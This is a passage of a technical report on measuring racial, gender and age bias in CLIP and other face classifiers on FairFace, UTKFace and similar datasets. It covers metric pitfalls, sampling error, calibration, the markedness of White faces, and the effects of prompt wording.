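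When gender labels are compared across races, a parity difference can also come from the choice of test images rather than from classifier errors. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) lists the number of FairFace validation images for each race and gender. Women make up 33 percent of the Middle Eastern faces and 51 percent of the Latino ones, so a classifier that made no mistakes would show a parity difference of 18 points between these two groups.

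Max Skew suits labels that nobody should get, such as "criminal". Al Sahili and colleagues use it to compare CLIP models of different sizes. In their example, a model calls 12 percent of Black men and 8 percent of White men criminals, which gives a Max Skew of 50 percent. Rates of 0.12 and 0.08 percent would give the same result, so the paper also reports the overall share of images with the harmful label. Very low rates make the measure unstable. If a model mislabels one person in a group of 800 and two in another group of 800, Max Skew is 100 percent. For race, the paper averages Max Skew over all 21 pairs of races, and the average doesn't show which pair is responsible for a high value.

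The names of these measures are not standard. Kärkkäinen and Joo use "balanced accuracy" to mean equal accuracy across groups, not accuracy with every class weighted equally. Their "maximum accuracy disparity" is the logarithm of the best group's accuracy divided by the worst group's. A network trained on LFWA+ was 2.3 times as accurate on Middle Eastern men as on Black women, a gap that looks small when expressed as 0.359 on this measure. The "skew" that Zhao and colleagues report for image search is also a logarithm, and compares a group's share of the search results with its share of the dataset.

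### When race is the class

When a model labels gender, its accuracy on Black faces and its accuracy on White faces are separate results, and both can be high. When it labels race, the group "Black faces" and the class "Black" contain the same pictures, so accuracy on Black faces is the recall for the label "Black". That recall doesn't depend on how often the model calls other people Black. A program that always answered "Black" would score 100 percent on Black faces and zero on everyone else.

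A milder version of this can happen in any model. If a model starts to label more faces "Black", accuracy on Black faces rises when the relabelled faces belong to Black people, but accuracy on Indian faces falls when they belong to Indian people whom the model had labelled correctly. Accuracy on the other groups stays the same only if every relabelled face already had a wrong label.

Hickmon tested CLIP on IdenProf's pictures of people at work and found that it was generally most accurate on Black people and did badly on White, Latino and Southeast Asian people. Those scores alone can't show whether CLIP recognised Black people especially well or used the label "Black" too often.

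Precision helps to tell these apart, but it has a weakness of its own. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, write it as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Here α is the share of test images that belong to the class. TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of images outside the class that wrongly get the label. Because of α, precision depends on who is in the dataset as well as on the model.

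CLIP's 2021 results on FairFace show how much precision can depend on the mix of groups in the test images. If the race test was a choice between White and everyone else, CLIP labeled 58.3 percent of White faces and 8.7 percent of other faces as White. White people make up 19 percent of the validation images, so the precision of "White" was about 61 percent. At the same two rates, precision would be about 99 percent on a collection that is 91 percent White, like IdenProf.

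When Hall, Chern and their co-authors tested how well CLIP recognises objects in pictures of men and of women, an uneven mix of images alone reversed which gender seemed to get worse results. They therefore recommend comparing groups by their true and false positive rates, or giving every group the same mix of images.

### One boundary and fourteen groups

Gadre and colleagues' gender results show how much an average can hide. The table gives the percentage of FairFace images on which each of their two models got the gender right. One model was trained on filtered web data with blurred faces, and the other was trained on the same data plus four more collections. The combined figures weight each group by its number of images.

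| | Filtered web data: men | Filtered web data: women | Filtered web data: both | Four more collections: men | Four more collections: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 79.3 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| East Asian | 80.7 | 98.2 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 83.0 | 97.2 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 97.1 |
| Latino | 90.4 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| Indian | 90.8 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
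| White | 91.3 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| All races | 87.6 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 92.8 | 95.0 |

The first model is more accurate on women than on men in all seven races. It labels about 720 men as women and only about 190 women as men. It labels 52 percent of the faces female, while the annotators labeled 47 percent female. The cutoff between the two labels is in the wrong place, as it was for CLIP on pictures of eyes, but this model labels too many faces female, especially those of Black, East Asian and Southeast Asian men.

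Breaking the results down by gender alone gives a gap of 8.8 points between men and women, and breaking them down by race alone gives a gap of the same size between Black and Middle Eastern faces. Only a breakdown by both shows the 18.9-point gap between Black men and East Asian women. The race breakdown is especially misleading for East Asian people. Their combined score of 89.4 percent is only a little below the overall 91.7, even though nearly one in five East Asian men get the wrong label and almost no East Asian women do.

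The second model's accuracy is 9.9 points higher than the first model's for Black men and 6.2 points lower for Black women. A rough calculation suggests that a different cutoff explains both changes. If the scores a model gives to Black men and to Black women follow bell curves of the same width, the first model's accuracies of 79.3 and 95.4 percent determine how far apart the curves are, and a cutoff halfway between them would give 89.4 percent for both groups. The second model gets 89.2 percent for both, so it probably separates Black men from Black women no better than the first and just divides the errors more evenly.

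The cutoff doesn't explain the whole gap. By the same calculation, the first model with the best possible cutoff for each race would reach about 93 percent on East Asian faces and 94 percent on White ones, still well above the 89 percent on Black faces. The model seems to have more trouble telling Black men from Black women, and the cutoff then determines which of them it mislabels. Other classifiers make the opposite mistake. Krishnan and colleagues trained five ordinary image networks to recognise gender on FairFace, and accuracy was lowest for Black women, at 74.9 percent on average.

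The worst-off group also changes from one dataset to another. On UTKFace, the model trained on filtered web data labels 95.4 percent of Black men correctly, 16 points more than on FairFace. Its worst group on UTKFace is Asian men, at 73.1 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for Asian women. A statement such as "the model fails on Black men" therefore needs to include the name of the test set.

A smaller gap can easily change direction, as it did with OpenAI's own CLIP. In Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues' tests on full faces, the largest version was 97.6 percent accurate on men and 93.7 percent on women. After the researchers chose a new cutoff to maximise balanced accuracy, it was 95.6 percent accurate on men and 96.1 percent on women. The images, embeddings and prompts were the same, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

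### Baselines

Every accuracy figure needs a baseline, the score of a program that ignores the picture. Zhao and colleagues give the baselines for random guessing on FairFace as 50 percent for gender, 14.3 percent for seven races and 11.1 percent for nine age bands. Always giving the most common answer would score 53 percent on gender and 19 percent on race.

One way to use a baseline is to ask how much of the distance from there to a perfect score the model covers:

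$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{100-\text{baseline}}$$

The model trained on filtered web data scores similarly on gender (91.7 percent) and the two-way race test (86.4 percent), but always giving the most common answer would score 53 percent on gender and 81 percent on race. The model therefore achieves 82 percent of the possible improvement over that baseline on gender and only 28 percent on race.

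Per-group accuracy on race needs a different baseline, which is how often the model uses each race's label overall. A model that assigns race labels at random, but answers "Black" 30 percent of the time and "Latino" 5 percent of the time, would be right about 30 percent of Black faces and 5 percent of Latino faces. Its accuracy would differ by 25 points between the groups even though it had learned nothing about either.

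Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, is harder to inflate by favoring common classes. With seven races, a model that guesses without using the image has an expected balanced accuracy of 14.3 percent, however it divides its guesses. But because a class with few images counts as much as a class with many, a few unusual photographs in a small class can change the result.

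### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the photographs that researchers could have used, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. If a model gets a share p of n images right, the usual 95 percent interval is

$$p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

FairFace's validation set averages about 780 images for each combination of race and gender. For a group of that size, an accuracy of 97 percent has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The difference between two such groups has a margin of about 1.7 points, because both scores are uncertain. The actual groups range from 396 Middle Eastern women to 1,122 White men, with margins of 1.7 and 1.0 points at the same accuracy.

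Many published gaps are smaller than that. In the 2021 test, CLIP correctly labeled the gender of 97.1 percent of Black women and 96.3 percent of Black men, a difference that could easily be chance. The 16-point gap between Black men and Black women in the model trained on filtered web data is far too large to be chance.

Comparing only the best and worst of many groups increases the effect of chance on the measured gap. Even if CLIP had been equally accurate on all fourteen groups in the 2021 gender test, chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 2.1 points between the highest and lowest scores. The observed gap was 3 points, so some of the difference is probably real, but most of it could be due to chance.

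Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this is a general problem. Random error pushes some groups' scores up and others down, which makes them look more different than they are. Every summary of the spread that they tested came out too high on average, including the gap between best and worst. For the variance, the square of the standard deviation, they work out the size of the excess:

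$$\text{expected measured variance}=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sigma_g^2$$

Here σ_g is the standard error of group g's accuracy, the square root in the interval formula above. The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the last term, which lowers the standard deviation of CLIP's fourteen gender scores from 0.93 to about 0.69 points.

The excess also makes comparisons between traits unreliable. If researchers divide the same test set into 5 races and then into 40 combinations of race and age, the second division has smaller groups, more random error and usually a larger apparent spread. Lum and colleagues examined a model that predicts income from census records. The usual calculation showed clear differences between groups in the model's true positive rate, but after the correction the data were compatible with no difference.

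The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the score each time. It doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because resampling adds more random error. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was 80 percent accurate on each of 100 groups, so the true variance in accuracy between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, the ordinary 95 percent bootstrap interval for that variance never included zero. They recommend a second correction for the error that the bootstrap adds.

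Dividing FairFace by race, gender and age gives 126 groups, some of them very small. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) reports that the training set has 2,972 pictures of White women in their twenties but 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. In a group of 22, one face changes the accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The validation set is about an eighth the size of the training set, so its smallest groups are too small to measure.

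These intervals account only for the choice of photographs. Wrong labels in the dataset and badly chosen prompts can shift a score by more than the interval suggests, and adding images of the same kind wouldn't reduce those errors.

### Confidence can differ between groups too

All the measures so far treat a label as either right or wrong. Many systems also use the model's confidence, for example by keeping only labels with a probability above 90 percent. This works well if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. The usual test is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

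$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. A model can be equally accurate on two groups and still be overconfident about one of them. The 90 percent rule would then let through more errors for that group.

Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, found calibration differences of this sort in two systems built on CLIP. The systems were Detic, which finds objects in pictures, and LSeg, which assigns an object label to every pixel. The researchers compared photographs of men with photographs of women, using 25,215 in all. For many of the 408 kinds of object, such as neckties, the calibration error depended on the gender of the person in the picture. The paper is unclear about which gender fared better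 for a given object, because it describes a larger calibration error for men as better calibration for men.

This evidence is indirect. The calibration test used object labels, so it doesn't show whether confidence in a gender label is more reliable for men or for women. It also left out CLIP. An earlier version of the paper, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), explains that the researchers couldn't use softmax to turn CLIP's similarities into probabilities because a picture can contain several objects at once. The same test would be possible for race or gender if CLIP picks one label from a list.

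Calibration has to be tested separately from accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration, depending on their training data. Further training consistently made the models more accurate but also increased their calibration error.

### What equal accuracy does not establish

A gender classifier that is 95 percent accurate on both men and women of every race can still produce a less reliable "woman" label for some races than for others. With FairFace's mix of images, the label would be right 95 percent of the time on Latino faces but only 90 percent of the time on Middle Eastern ones. Most of the Middle Eastern faces belong to men, so mislabeled men make up a larger share of the faces labeled "woman".

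Two groups can also have equal accuracy on race but get different wrong labels. For example, a model could mislabel a tenth of each group, spreading its errors for one group across six other races but labeling everyone it gets wrong in the other group as White. A survey based on these labels would then overcount White people.

A measured gap also covers only the groups in the dataset. Kärkkäinen and Joo found very few pictures of Native Americans and of Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and dropped both categories from FairFace, so no gap measured on that dataset can show how a model treats them. The correct answers in FairFace are also the judgements of people who looked at the pictures, so equal accuracy across groups means that the model agrees with those people equally often for each group.

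Lum and colleagues warn that small measured differences "do not guarantee that the system is fair or free from adverse impacts". The same error rate can harm one group more than another, depending on what happens after a mistake. It can also produce very different numbers of mistakes. A camera system that scans people in one neighbourhood ten times as often as people in another will make about ten times as many errors there if it is equally accurate in both.

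## Why does CLIP so often fail to label White people as White?

In the 2021 FairFace test, zero-shot CLIP correctly labeled 58.3 percent of White faces and 91.3 percent of all other faces. Hickmon found that it also did poorly on White people pictured at work. These results are surprising because a model usually does best on what it has seen most, and White people outnumber every other group in web images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports about four times as many White people as Black people, the next largest group, in a public collection of 400 million images and captions.

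The two-way scoring may explain some of these failures. If CLIP chose among seven races, one answer counted as correct for a White face and six for any other face, so random guesses would be correct for about 14 percent of White faces and 86 percent of the rest. But the linear probe did far better on White faces using the same embeddings, so the prompts also contribute to the failures.

### What captions leave out

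The usual explanation comes from linguistics. A word is "marked" when it carries an extra sign for something that speakers treat as a departure from the normal case: "lion" is unmarked and "lioness" is marked. Race can work the same way. Where White people are the assumed default, a writer mentions race mainly when the person is not White. For CLIP, the argument goes like this:

1. The caption of a picture of a White woman reads "woman reading in a park". If the woman is Black, the caption sometimes reads "Black woman reading in a park".
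2. Training therefore moves pictures of White people towards texts with no race word, and moves some pictures of Black people towards texts that have one.
3. The words "white person" rarely accompany an ordinary picture of a White person. They turn up more often where race is the subject or where the picture shows a contrast.
4. For a White face, "a photo of a person" is then a strong match, and adding "white" helps little or makes the match worse. For a Black face, adding "Black" helps a lot.

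Direct evidence for the first step comes from COCO, a collection of photographs, each with five captions written by paid workers. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched these captions for racial terms, checking "white" and "black" by hand because both words have other uses. The workers mentioned race 0.03 percent of the time when describing people who appear White, and 0.54 percent of the time when describing people who appear Black. In 26.9 percent of the cases where they described someone as White, the same caption also mentioned someone of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

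These rates partly explain why CLIP so often fails to label White people as White. Images of lighter-skinned people outnumber images of darker-skinned people by about nine to one in COCO, but the captions mention race 18 times as often for Black people as for White people. So COCO probably has about twice as many captions that call someone Black as captions that call someone White.

But CLIP wasn't trained on COCO's captions, and people paid to describe a picture may write differently from people who post one. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on images and captions from the web. CLIP ranked the right caption among its top five for 54.1 percent of the images of darker-skinned people and 50.6 percent of the images of lighter-skinned people. The researchers suggest this may be because captions usually don't mention skin tone when it is lighter.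 Only 318 of the images showed darker-skinned people, though, so the 54.1 percent figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Letting CLIP leave race out

In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested how often CLIP matches a photo of a person best with a prompt that doesn't mention race. They used ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, and the 86,744 images in FairFace's training set. For each image they compared eight prompts: "a photo of a person" and seven that added a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted an image as unmarked if the neutral prompt scored highest.

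CLIP left 47.9 percent of White faces without a race label. The figure was just under 17 percent for Middle Eastern faces, about 5 percent or less for Black and Latino faces, and under 1.5 percent for Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces.

In the same test with gender and age prompts, CLIP treated men and younger adults as the default more often than women, children and older people. It ranked the neutral prompt above both gender prompts for 26.7 percent of men and 15.2 percent of women. It ranked the neutral prompt above all the age prompts for 57.9 percent of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7 percent of people over 70 and fewer than 1 percent of children under ten. The traits also combine, with CLIP leaving race unmarked for at least 40 percent of White men in every age band but for fewer than 15 percent of Black women in any.

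A second measure in the study uses no prompts. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images in a group:

$$s(G)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

The similarity between CLIP's encodings of faces of the same race was lowest for White faces, at 0.573, and highest for Indian faces, at 0.626. Wolfe and Caliskan take this to mean that CLIP pays less attention to race when it encodes a White face. The difference could also reflect how Kärkkäinen and Joo collected the pictures, since photographs from fewer places may look more alike for reasons unrelated to race.

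A scattered group is harder to match with a single prompt, but this effect looks small. In a large group, the highest average cosine similarity any one text embedding could reach is about the square root of s, which is 0.76 for White faces and 0.79 for Indian faces. Real prompts score around 0.25, far below both limits.

### Changing one trait at a time

FairFace's photographs differ in more than race. If the White people in them smiled more or were better lit, that could affect how well their photos match "a photo of a person". To address this, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on CausalFace, a set of computer-generated faces.

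CausalFace contains 18,000 pictures built from 100 random faces. Each face was turned into six people, a man and a woman of each of three races (White, Black and Asian), who were as alike as possible in everything else. Each person has 30 pictures, one original and 29 that change only the age, the smile, the lighting or the angle of the head. Human raters checked that the changes had worked.

Hausladen and colleagues also used ViT-B/32, and compared the generated faces with adult faces from FairFace and UTKFace. For each race, they calculated the percentage of images that match the neutral prompt better than the prompt naming that race:

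$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos(v_i,t_{\text{neutral}})>\cos(v_i,t_{\text{race}})\right]$$

Here N is the number of images of that race, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The paper calls this percentage "markedness", which is confusing because a high value means the trait goes unmarked. The same formula works for gender.

| Percentage preferring the neutral prompt | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
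|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.15 | 54.12 | 32.58 |
| Black | 1.00 | 3.92 | 2.89 |
| Asian | 0.05 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Men | 2.90 | 0.00 | 20.84 |
| Women | 6.63 | 0.00 | 11.59 |

The race result is very robust. It holds on CausalFace, where the White, Black and Asian faces have the same range of ages, smiles, lighting and poses, so those traits can't be the cause. White faces do have slightly darker backgrounds than the others, and the 6,000 White pictures show only 200 different people, but these flaws are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points. The size of the effect does depend on the pictures, since the figure for White faces is about 22 points lower on UTKFace than on FairFace.

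The gender result is much less reliable. Men are the less marked gender on UTKFace, women are on CausalFace, and neither is ever unmarked on FairFace. Wolfe and Caliskan, also using FairFace, found that men were unmarked 26.7 percent of the time and women 15.2 percent. Leaving out children doesn't explain the conflict, because Wolfe and Caliskan found unmarked adults too. The two studies may have worded their gender prompts differently.

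Another result from Hausladen and colleagues complicates step 4 of the markedness argument. On CausalFace, Asian women matched "a photo of a person" best and Black men worst, but White faces should match it best if CLIP simply represented a person as a White person. CLIP seems to match White faces to the neutral prompt because adding "white" helps the match so little, not because they fit "person" unusually well.

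Most of the study is about social judgements, such as how closely a face matches "a photo of a friendly person" compared with the neutral prompt. The researchers measured how much the score changed between pictures that differed in one trait. Swapping one person for another of the same race and gender changed it most. Smiling changed it more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age.

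The experiment shows that unrecorded features, such as expression and lighting, can affect these scores as much as the labeled traits do. On the generated faces, CLIP's judgements of Black women changed with age in a distinctive way, but this pattern was not evident in FairFace or UTKFace, where expression and lighting vary freely. Because the scores aren't race labels, the experiment doesn't show that expression or lighting can change the race CLIP assigns.

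### From "person" to the wrong race

A face that matches "person" better than "white person" will not necessarily get the wrong race label. The label depends on whether "white person" beats the other races, and the neutral prompt isn't on that list. Three photographs of White people with invented similarities show the difference:

| | Photo A | Photo B | Photo C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a person | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
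| a photo of a white person | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.255 |
| a photo of a Latino person | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Prefers the neutral prompt to "white person"? | yes | yes | no |
| Race label | White | Latino | Latino |

The markedness formula gives the same result for A and B, but CLIP labels only A correctly. CLIP mislabels C even though it scores "white person" above "person". Wolfe and Caliskan say they did not examine whether CLIP picks the correct race, and Hausladen and colleagues left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

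Together, though, the two studies give a rough lower limit on the error rate. On FairFace, "person" scored higher than "white person" for 54.1 percent of White faces, and higher than all seven race prompts for 47.9 percent. If the two samples are comparable, then for the difference, about 6 percent of White faces, another race prompt scored higher than both "person" and "white person", so CLIP would mislabel them. Nobody reported which race prompt scored highest for the 47.9 percent, so these results guarantee an error rate of only about 6 percent. The 2021 test, which used a larger CLIP model, found about 42 percent.

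CLIP labels the gender of men and women almost equally well, even though Wolfe and Caliskan found men unmarked nearly twice as often as women. The prompt for men may match a man's face weakly, but the only alternative, the prompt for women, matches it even less. An unmarked trait seems to cause errors only when another label matches almost as well.

### Rival explanations

**"White" is also a colour.** The word appears in captions about shirts, walls and snow, which could pull the embedding of "white person" away from images of White people. But "black" is a colour too, and CLIP scores the prompt that names their race highest for at least 96 percent of Black faces in each of the three collections, so a second meaning alone doesn't make a prompt fail. It probably matters more when captions seldom apply the word to people. If so, the colour explanation depends partly on markedness.

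Replacing "white" with "Caucasian" on the seven-race list would help to separate the two explanations. "Caucasian" has no colour meaning, but it isn't common in captions either. If accuracy rose sharply, the colour meaning would be the more likely cause. CLIP's high score on RFW, which calls this group "Caucasian", can't settle the question, because RFW's label list is also shorter.

**Image captions rarely contain the phrase "non-white".** If the 2021 test used one prompt for White and one for non-White, CLIP had few training examples for the second. That prompt would also contain the word "white", so the two embeddings may have been very close together. This could explain much of the 58.3 percent, but not the markedness results or Hickmon's low scores on White people, because the prompts in those studies named individual races.

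**The categories overlap.** People also find it hard to tell some White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart. Two annotators labelled the same 648 images for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, and disagreement was high among these three groups. Their overall agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.41 among the workers who labelled ethnicity in Garcia and colleagues' web images. Middle Eastern faces were the second most often unmarked in Wolfe and Caliskan's test, which also fits this explanation.

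The best evidence for blurred borders comes from shorter label lists. CLIP labels 97 to 98 percent of White faces correctly on RFW and BFW, which have no Latino or Middle Eastern category. Even if "white person" is a weak prompt, it almost always scores higher than "Asian" or "Indian" on a White face. But blurred borders can't be the full explanation, because the probe separated White faces from all others, including FairFace's Latino and Middle Eastern faces, with about 93 percent accuracy. This suggests that the border is fairly clear in the image embeddings, but that the prompts set it in a different place.

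Applied to FairFace's validation images, the 2021 figures mean that CLIP failed to label about 870 White faces as White and wrongly labeled about 770 other faces as White. These errors nearly cancel out, so CLIP used the label for 18 percent of all faces, compared with 19 percent for the annotators.

This counts against the simplest version of the markedness explanation, in which "white person" scores too low on every face. CLIP would then use the label too rarely, but it uses it about as often as it should, on the wrong faces. The problem seems to be that the prompt matches the wrong faces, more than that it scores too low overall. Markedness could still be the cause if the few captions that say "white" go with unusual pictures. The colour meaning of "white" could also be the cause. In either case, the blurred borders between categories would then determine which faces CLIP mislabels, since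 a poorly matched prompt does the most harm where another label fits almost as well.

Two further results would help settle the matter. The first is a count of the wrong labels CLIP gives White faces. If nearly all of them are "Latino" and "Middle Eastern", the borders between those categories and "White" matter most, whereas a wide spread would point to the prompt. The second is CLIP's race accuracy on White faces that it matches to "person", compared with its accuracy on other White faces. If markedness causes the errors, they should be concentrated in the first group.

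### A low score for the default person

CLIP can have low accuracy on White faces without treating White people badly. For some White faces, "a photo of a person" scores higher than every race prompt, so CLIP describes the person without mentioning race. This almost never happens for Asian or Black people. Machine-written descriptions of the people in LAION-400M follow a similar pattern. The topics most closely tied to White people include ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while those for other groups include religions, regional sports and, for Middle Eastern men, weapons and the military.

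Image generators also default to White people. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and collected 3,200 pictures. More than 96 percent of the people in each model's pictures appeared White. Gemini mostly produced women, while GPT mostly produced men.

Mislabelling White faces can also make the labels for other groups less accurate. With a seven-race list, the 870 or so White faces that CLIP gets wrong would end up under other labels. FairFace's validation set has only 1,209 Middle Eastern faces, so if CLIP labelled a few hundred White faces "Middle Eastern", that label would become much less reliable. Counting people by these labels would also make a mostly White set of pictures look more diverse than it is.

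Being the default in labelling doesn't guarantee White people an advantage in image search. A search for "a photo of a person" ranks pictures by how well each face matches that text, regardless of whether a race prompt would match it better. Among the generated faces, this search would tend to rank Asian women first and Black men last, with White people in between.

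## How much do the choice of words and the list of labels change the result?

Rewording the prompts seems to change CLIP's accuracy on gender by only a few percentage points, but there are signs that it matters more for race and age. Changing the list of labels can have a much larger effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding one label changed the result for about three in ten children aged three to nine.

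### Repeating OpenAI's test without its prompts

OpenAI never published the prompts for its 2021 FairFace scores, so anyone who repeats the test has to guess them. Lucas Ceschini did this in *CLIP FairFace Classification*, a page of research notes. Ceschini based the prompts on a list of 14 labels that OpenAI had described for a related experiment, one for the men and one for the women of each race. The prompts included "a photo of a black man" and "a photo of an east asian woman", and Ceschini took the gender from whichever one matched best. If CLIP matched an Indian woman with "a photo of a latino woman", the gender still counted as correct. Ceschini explains in *Methodology*, another page of the notes, that this rule was also a guess because OpenAI's paper doesn't describe the one it used.

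| Gender accuracy | OpenAI, 2021 | Ceschini's repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.7 | 93.2 |
| White | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| Latino | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 96.3 | 95.3 |
| East Asian | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| All | 97.0 | 95.1 |

Ceschini's repeat scored 1.9 points lower overall than OpenAI's test, a difference of about 200 faces. The group with the lowest score changed from White to Black faces, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores by race grew from 2.1 to 3.9 points.

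Wording may explain some of this. A caption would more likely say "Latina" than "a photo of a latino woman", and accuracy on Latino faces fell by 2.5 points. But Ceschini used the standard ViT-L/14, and OpenAI may have used another version that takes larger images, or cropped the faces differently. Without the original prompts, nobody can separate these causes.

### Which words separate the groups best

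OpenAI trained CLIP on images with captions, so a prompt should work better if it reads like a caption. Its researchers found that putting an object's name into "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the bare name. Averaging 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Those tests were on objects and animals, so the gain for demographic labels could be larger or smaller.

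Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging CLIP for Inferring Sensitive Information and Improving Model Fairness*, compared phrases for people. They measured how similar each UTKFace picture was to a prompt, sorted the pictures into clusters with similar scores, and checked how well the clusters matched the dataset's labels. The labels were split into two groups each for age (under 35 or older), race (White or not) and gender (men or women). The match is measured by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the groups perfectly and about 0 if the clusters are random.

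| Age prompt | Index | Race prompt | Index | Gender prompt | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old person | 0.15 | White person | 0.011 | woman | 0.66 |
| older person | 0.26 | Caucasian person | 0.094 | female | 0.54 |
| senior person | 0.21 | person of color | 0.19 | lady | 0.65 |
| young person | 0.24 | non-white | 0.005 | man | 0.67 |
| several together | 0.26 | several together | 0.065 | several together | 0.70 |

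The index is easier to read as an accuracy. With two clusters, two groups of equal size and equally common errors in both, a share a of correctly placed pictures gives

$$\text{index}\approx(2a-1)^2$$

By this formula, "woman" would put about 91 percent of the pictures in the right group and "female" about 87 percent. The figure would be 72 percent for "person of color", 65 percent for "Caucasian person" and 55 percent for "White person", which is barely better than guessing. These figures are rough because the real groups aren't quite equal in size.

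The choice of trait matters more than the choice of words, as Zhang and Chunara also conclude. Even the worst gender prompt scores higher than every prompt for race or age. Within race, wording still makes a big difference. Replacing "White" with "Caucasian" raises the index slightly, which is some evidence that the colour meaning of "white" lowers it. Zhang and Chunara suggest the gain may be small because captions rarely use "Caucasian".

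A prompt with a low index may still work in an ordinary test. The clusters depend on how similar each picture is to the prompt, which can vary with lighting or background as well as with race. In an ordinary test, CLIP compares several prompts on the same picture, so anything that raises or lowers all the similarities equally doesn't affect which prompt it chooses.

CLIP also did better with "female" in a study by Chettaoui and colleagues. They used the prompts "A photo of a female person" and "A photo of a male person" on BFW, and CLIP labelled 97.9 percent of women and 99.0 percent of men correctly. Zhang and Chunara's template produced "A photo of a female", without "person". Captions also use "a female" for birds and other animals, which might explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different pictures and methods.

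For age, the word has to fit the tester's cutoff. Zhang and Chunara set theirs at 35, and few people would call a 40-year-old "an old person". "Older" is looser and did better. FairFace uses nine age bands, and a label like "30-39 year old" names the band exactly but doesn't read like a caption. "Middle-aged" is ordinary English, but it can't replace the range because it covers at least two bands and has no fixed limits. A tester could write a separate prompt for every year of age, such as "a photo of a 34-year-old man", and group the results by band. Those prompts would sound more like captions.

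### Using many prompts for one label

Grouping prompts is also what Ceschini tried for gender. *Age, Race and Gender Prompt Ensemble*, a further page of the notes, describes prompts built from three lists of words:

- gender: man, woman
- age: young, middle-aged, old
- race: black, white, hispanic, latino, indian, asian, arabic

Each prompt begins "a photo of a" and contains a gender word, alone or with an age word, a race word or both. That makes 1 + 3 + 7 + 21 = 32 prompts for men and the same 32 for women. CLIP compares the picture with all 64, and a simple rule then turns the 64 similarities into one gender. One rule adds up all the similarities for each gender and picks the larger total. The other adds up only the k best for each gender:

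$$S_k(g)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(v,\,t_{g,j}\right)$$

Here v is the picture's embedding, and t_{g,1}, t_{g,2} and so on are the embeddings of the prompts for gender g, ordered from best match to worst. With k = 1, only the best match counts, as in Ceschini's repeat of OpenAI's test. With k = 32, the rule adds up the scores of all the prompts for that gender.

Suppose the picture shows an elderly Black man with long hair. The similarities below are invented, and the example uses six pairs of prompts instead of the 32.

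| The prompt says | … man | … woman |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a … | 0.230 | 0.233 |
| a photo of an old … | 0.255 | 0.246 |
| a photo of a black … | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| a photo of an old black … | 0.271 | 0.262 |
| a photo of a young … | 0.205 | 0.219 |
| a photo of a young asian … | 0.180 | 0.196 |

With the plain pair in the first row, CLIP would wrongly label this person a woman. Adding "old" and "black" makes both prompts match the picture better, so the remaining difference between them is mostly gender, and the "man" prompt scores higher. The three highest scores add up to 0.774 for men and 0.755 for women, so the top-3 rule gives the right answer. Adding up all six gives 1.389 for men and 1.403 for women, which is the wrong answer. The last two rows compare a young Asian man with a young Asian woman, which has little to do with this face.

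Adding up everything has a further limit. If all the embeddings have length 1, then

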